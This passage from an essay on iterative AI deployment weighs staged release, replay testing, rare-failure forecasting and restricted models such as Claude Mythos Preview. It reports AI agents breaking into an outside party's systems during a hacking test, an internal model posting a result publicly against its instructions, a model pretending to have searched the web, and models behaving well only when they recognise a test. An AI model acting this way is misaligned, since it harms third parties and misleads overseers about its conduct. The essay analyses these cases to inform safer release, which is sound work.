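Collier, reviewing a 2025 book that makes Yudkowsky's case, went further than Christiano. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, which disputes the review, quotes Collier as arguing that people will have more than one chance if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. But continuous progress can still leave too little time. The first clear warnings might appear when AI has half the capability needed to cause an irreversible disaster. If capability grows smoothly and doubles every year, developers then have a year to respond. If it doubles every three months, just as smoothly, they have three months, and a repair that takes six months will come too late.

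Gradual progress can also produce a sudden danger. Suppose an attack requires 20 consecutive successful steps. An AI that succeeds at each step 50% of the time will complete the attack about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step, it will complete the attack 12% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Measuring success at individual steps could reveal the growing danger, while watching only for completed attacks would give little warning.

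Christiano was less optimistic that companies would use the warnings. Companies can build valuable products without solving the problem of controlling much more powerful AI, so commercial failures may not force them to solve it in time. Christiano also expected only a few years between AI doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work and AI doing most of it.

People who accept that the danger is real disagree about its size. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible but rejects the view that it is more than 98% likely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a UK government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Even the lower estimate is far too high a risk for iterative deployment, which relies on learning from failures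 after they happen.

### Gradual progress and the decision to stop

In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, a text-writing model. It later attributed this caution to its earlier belief that progress would come in a sudden jump, which had led it to treat weak systems as if they were more dangerous than they seemed. It contrasted that caution with its newer view of progress as "continuous".

Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in planning that release, rejected this account. According to Nolan, he replied that none of the caution had depended on expecting a jump. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which Brundage saw as an early example of iterative deployment. If he is right, believing that progress is gradual is no reason to be less careful. His objection to demanding overwhelming evidence of imminent danger is especially strong for irreversible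 failures, because the first such evidence may be the failure itself.

Mowshowitz doubted that progress would stay smooth enough for OpenAI's argument to hold. AI could go through what Mowshowitz calls "phase changes", when existing precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat, without leaping from useless to all-powerful. Possible past examples include GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Another phase change might come when AI no longer needs a person to supervise any part of a job. A single gain in ability could both make a safeguard fail and increase the resulting damage.

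Mowshowitz still supported iterative deployment for now, on condition that developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". OpenAI said that if a future model proved too risky, it might test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release something the model had developed instead of the model itself. To switch to these methods in time, a developer has to act before a catastrophe, for example when a test result crosses a limit it set in advance.

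The developer also has to be able to withdraw the model. In 2019, critics wanted OpenAI to release the full GPT-2 model for download at once. It turned out to be harmless, but Mowshowitz points out that nobody knew this beforehand, and a staged release let OpenAI find out while it could still stop the release.

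## What public release adds to private testing

Premise 6 requires that learning from deployment does less harm than it prevents. Whether it does depends on the developer's alternatives. Its staff could use the model first, trusted outsiders could test it, a small share of customers could get it early, or the developer could run the new model on past conversations. If the developer could have learned the same thing with less harm in one of these ways, what it learned is not a reason for public release.

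### What scale reveals

Some failures are too rare to find in a test of ordinary size. If a model does something dangerous once in 10 million queries, 100,000 tests have about a 1% chance of showing it. A service with a billion queries a day would produce the failure about 100 times a day, but someone would still have to notice it. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless query in 100,000 would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day alongside those 100 cases.

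A developer can get much of this advantage without releasing the model to everyone. Suppose one user in 1,000 has access, and at that scale the service handles a million queries a day and the failure occurs about once in ten days. If the developer notices the first case and takes a week to fix it, the expected number of further failures that week is 0.7, compared with about 700 under full release. The drawback is that the limited release takes days longer to reveal the flaw.

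Staged release works only if the early users resemble the later ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that staged release may miss some uses of a model, and that outside testers may worry about losing access if they share unflattering results. It suggested letting a neutral board choose who gets early access.

| Method | What it can reveal | People at risk | Can the developer reverse it? |
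|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of old conversations | Fairly common failures in familiar uses | Almost nobody, if the tools are simulated | Yes |
| Internal use | Failures during long, real tasks | Staff, and outsiders if the model can reach them | Access yes, outside actions not always |
| Trusted testers | Skilled misuse and specialist uses | Testers and people their work affects | Mostly, unless the weights leak |
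| Staged public access | Unexpected uses and rarer failures | A growing share of the public | Access yes, harm already done no |
| Full access on the developer's servers | Very rare failures and adaptive attacks | Everyone | Access yes, harm already done no |
| Downloadable weights | Uses and flaws the developer would not have looked for | Everyone | No |

Private testing can hurt outsiders too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how agents taking a hacking test broke into another party's systems in the Hugging Face incident, named after the company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, so in this respect the private test was more dangerous than the product. The long-running model that OpenAI was using internally in 2026 also posted a result publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code,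 although its instructions allowed only an internal Slack message. The leak was harmless, and OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but it couldn't undo the leak because other people had already copied the method into their own work.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A developer can sometimes estimate how often a failure will happen before seeing it once. A model's answers vary, so a query that gets a safe answer on the first try might get a dangerous one on the fiftieth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that each test query would produce the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities show how close the model came to failing, even if every answer in the test was safe.

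Much of the danger comes from the few worst queries, so they forecast how bad the worst query would be as the number of queries grew. If p(n) is the probability for the worst query to expect among n, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also deals with record floods, suggests that for many behaviours

−ln p(n) ≈ C·n^(−d)

where C and d are constants estimated from the ten worst test queries. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −ln p by the same fraction. Suppose the worst query among 100 produces the behaviour 0.01% of the time, and the worst among 1,000 does so 0.1% of the time. The value of −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If the pattern continues, the worst query among 10,000 will produce the behaviour about 0.6% of the time, and the worst among 100,000 about 2% of the time.

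Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of misuse risk on Claude models, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A developer who relies on an underestimate could release a dangerous model.

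With a tenfold margin of error, a forecast of ten failures a day means the true number could easily be one or 100. That may still be accurate enough to justify stopping a release if even one failure would be a disaster. But Jones and colleagues only studied deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, and they assumed that later queries would resemble earlier ones. They didn't test attackers who adapt or users who find new uses for a model. Testers also can't forecast a behaviour until someone has thought of it.

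### Replaying old conversations

In replay, a new model writes the next reply in a past conversation. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, because it starts from what users asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how well replay predicts the behaviour of new OpenAI models. They used other models to count known kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and search for new ones. After release, they made the same measurements on real conversations with the new model to check their predictions.

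OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analyses about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI finalised its predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at real use. Where the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual tests, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in seven. The median error across the GPT-5 series was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7.

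The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which better engineering could reduce.

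Overall, replay did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its predictions were closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed a lot, but for only three of the other nine. This is useful because a developer would most want to know about the big changes. But before release nobody knows which behaviours will change a lot, and a predicted jump could be an error in the simulation.

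Replay also makes it harder for a model to behave well only because it recognises a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of traditional tests.

OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times a day. Public use can therefore reveal many failures that are too rare for replay to measure but still happen often. The forecasting method could cover some of this gap if someone guesses what to look for.

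Replay also depends on earlier deployment, which supplies the conversations. Outsiders can use public conversations instead. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed about 100,000 chats that volunteers had shared in 2023 and 2024, and its predictions were within about a factor of three on average. But for six kinds of failure linked to agents' work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Old chats are little help in predicting how a model will behave when it can edit files and run programs.

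Agents are also difficult to test, because an untested model with real tools could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI used a second model to imitate the responses of files, websites and programs. A third model was right only about half the time when asked to tell simulated runs from real ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, and that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of how Astra behaves on the work OpenAI's staff do, but the public may ask for very different things.

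### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Developers have also delayed or restricted release to give other people time. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four sizes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model nine months after the announcement. Meanwhile, OpenAI worked with four research organisations and watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse but no sign that they were carrying it out. It acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals would be harder to spot.

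The stages of GPT-2's release were different sizes of the model, not successive repairs to it. Delaying the full model gave people time to study GPT-2 and work on ways to detect its writing, but it didn't make the full model fail less often. OpenAI also couldn't have extended the delay indefinitely, because students at two universities replicated GPT-2 and one group published its version.

Anthropic had a more concrete reason to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. In April 2026 it gave the model to selected partners, eventually about 50, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000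 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla used the model to fix hundreds of bugs in Firefox.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software had much less success. By 22 May, developers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported to them, or 6%, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, they had patched 629 of 5,087, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Although the share doubled, the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. In May, Anthropic could fairly say that most of the reports were still within the 90 days it allows for a fix, but by November only the newer ones were.

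In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without details. Anthropic's dashboard now includes a digital fingerprint of each finding the company has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic publishes the details, outsiders can check them against the fingerprints, but until then they still have to take the findings on trust.

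Defenders had little time before the next release. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for a public model of this kind. Less than three weeks later, it released Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) called a safer version for general use. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, while approved users can get a version without some of the safeguards. The June release therefore gave the public most of the model but kept the most dangerous part restricted.

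This kind of split has become common. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all limit their most capable hacking models to vetted users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 over several weeks, at first only to users the White House had approved.

### When nobody can withdraw the model

A developer can reverse a staged release only while it controls the weights, because anyone with a copy can keep running the model. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the launch, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

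The developer of a downloadable model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. If 90% of users switch to a version without a certain flaw, and everyone uses the model equally, accidents caused by that flaw fall by 90%. But attackers can keep the old version, so the correction may not stop any of their attacks. The developer also can't see what happens on other people's computers, and has no conversations to replay unless users send them.

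Open weights help researchers find and report flaws. Researchers can examine the model without permission and publish unfavorable results without fear of losing access. They can also repair their own copies, but a repair helps only the people who adopt it, and people who want to use the model for harm have no reason to adopt it.

### Whether anyone can act on a report

Public use adds little if the people who can fix the model don't hear about its failures. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that flaw reporting in general-purpose AI lags far behind that in software security. It recommends standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw and protect researchers from legal action, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

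When a flaw lies in a shared model, several companies may have to act on it. If a customer tells a pharmacy that its chatbot gave bad advice on warfarin, the pharmacy can change the chatbot's instructions, but only the company that made the model can retrain it for everybody. Other pharmacies using the model also need to be warned.

OpenAI has AI models search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsens, then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong. This could catch problems that users don't report, but it would miss flattering answers that leave them happy but misinformed.

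Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news stories and submissions. They let one company learn from another's failures, but their totals aren't failure rates. The number of entries is roughly

failures per use × amount of use × share of failures that someone records

Suppose recorded failures double while use quadruples. The failure rate has halved if people still record the same share of failures, but it hasn't changed if they now record half that share. The share probably varies a lot, because the news is more likely to cover the first chatbot to invent a court case than the thousandth. Waymo's data avoids most of this problem because its miles are counted and crash reports are mandatory.

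### Who bears the cost of learning

Early users suffer many of the failures that a developer learns from, while later users and the company get much of the benefit. ChatGPT's users at least choose to use it, but the owners of the systems that OpenAI's agents broke into had not agreed to be involved.

The value of public release depends on what the developer could have learned without it. Suppose public release causes 1,000 harmful failures before the developer fixes the flaws, and the lessons prevent 10,000 later ones. Replay and a small trial might have taught the developer enough to prevent 9,000 later failures while causing only 50. Compared with that, public release causes 950 more failures and prevents 1,000 more, a net reduction of 50. The people harmed by the additional 950 may also be different from those who benefit.

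Delaying a release also does harm. Without the new model, some people miss good medical advice or fail to catch a fraud, and nobody files an incident report about it. People can also lose a way to defend their computer systems. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That was over 20 times the number of patches in open-source projects that Anthropic knew of by 22 May. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including the defence of computer systems.

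This argument is strong against holding back every model until it is safe, but weaker where developers can offer most of a model's benefits while restricting its most dangerous abilities, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Earlier access also wouldn't necessarily have helped the people with the most flaws to fix. Anthropic said its business customers patched faster largely because they were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. Some volunteers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.
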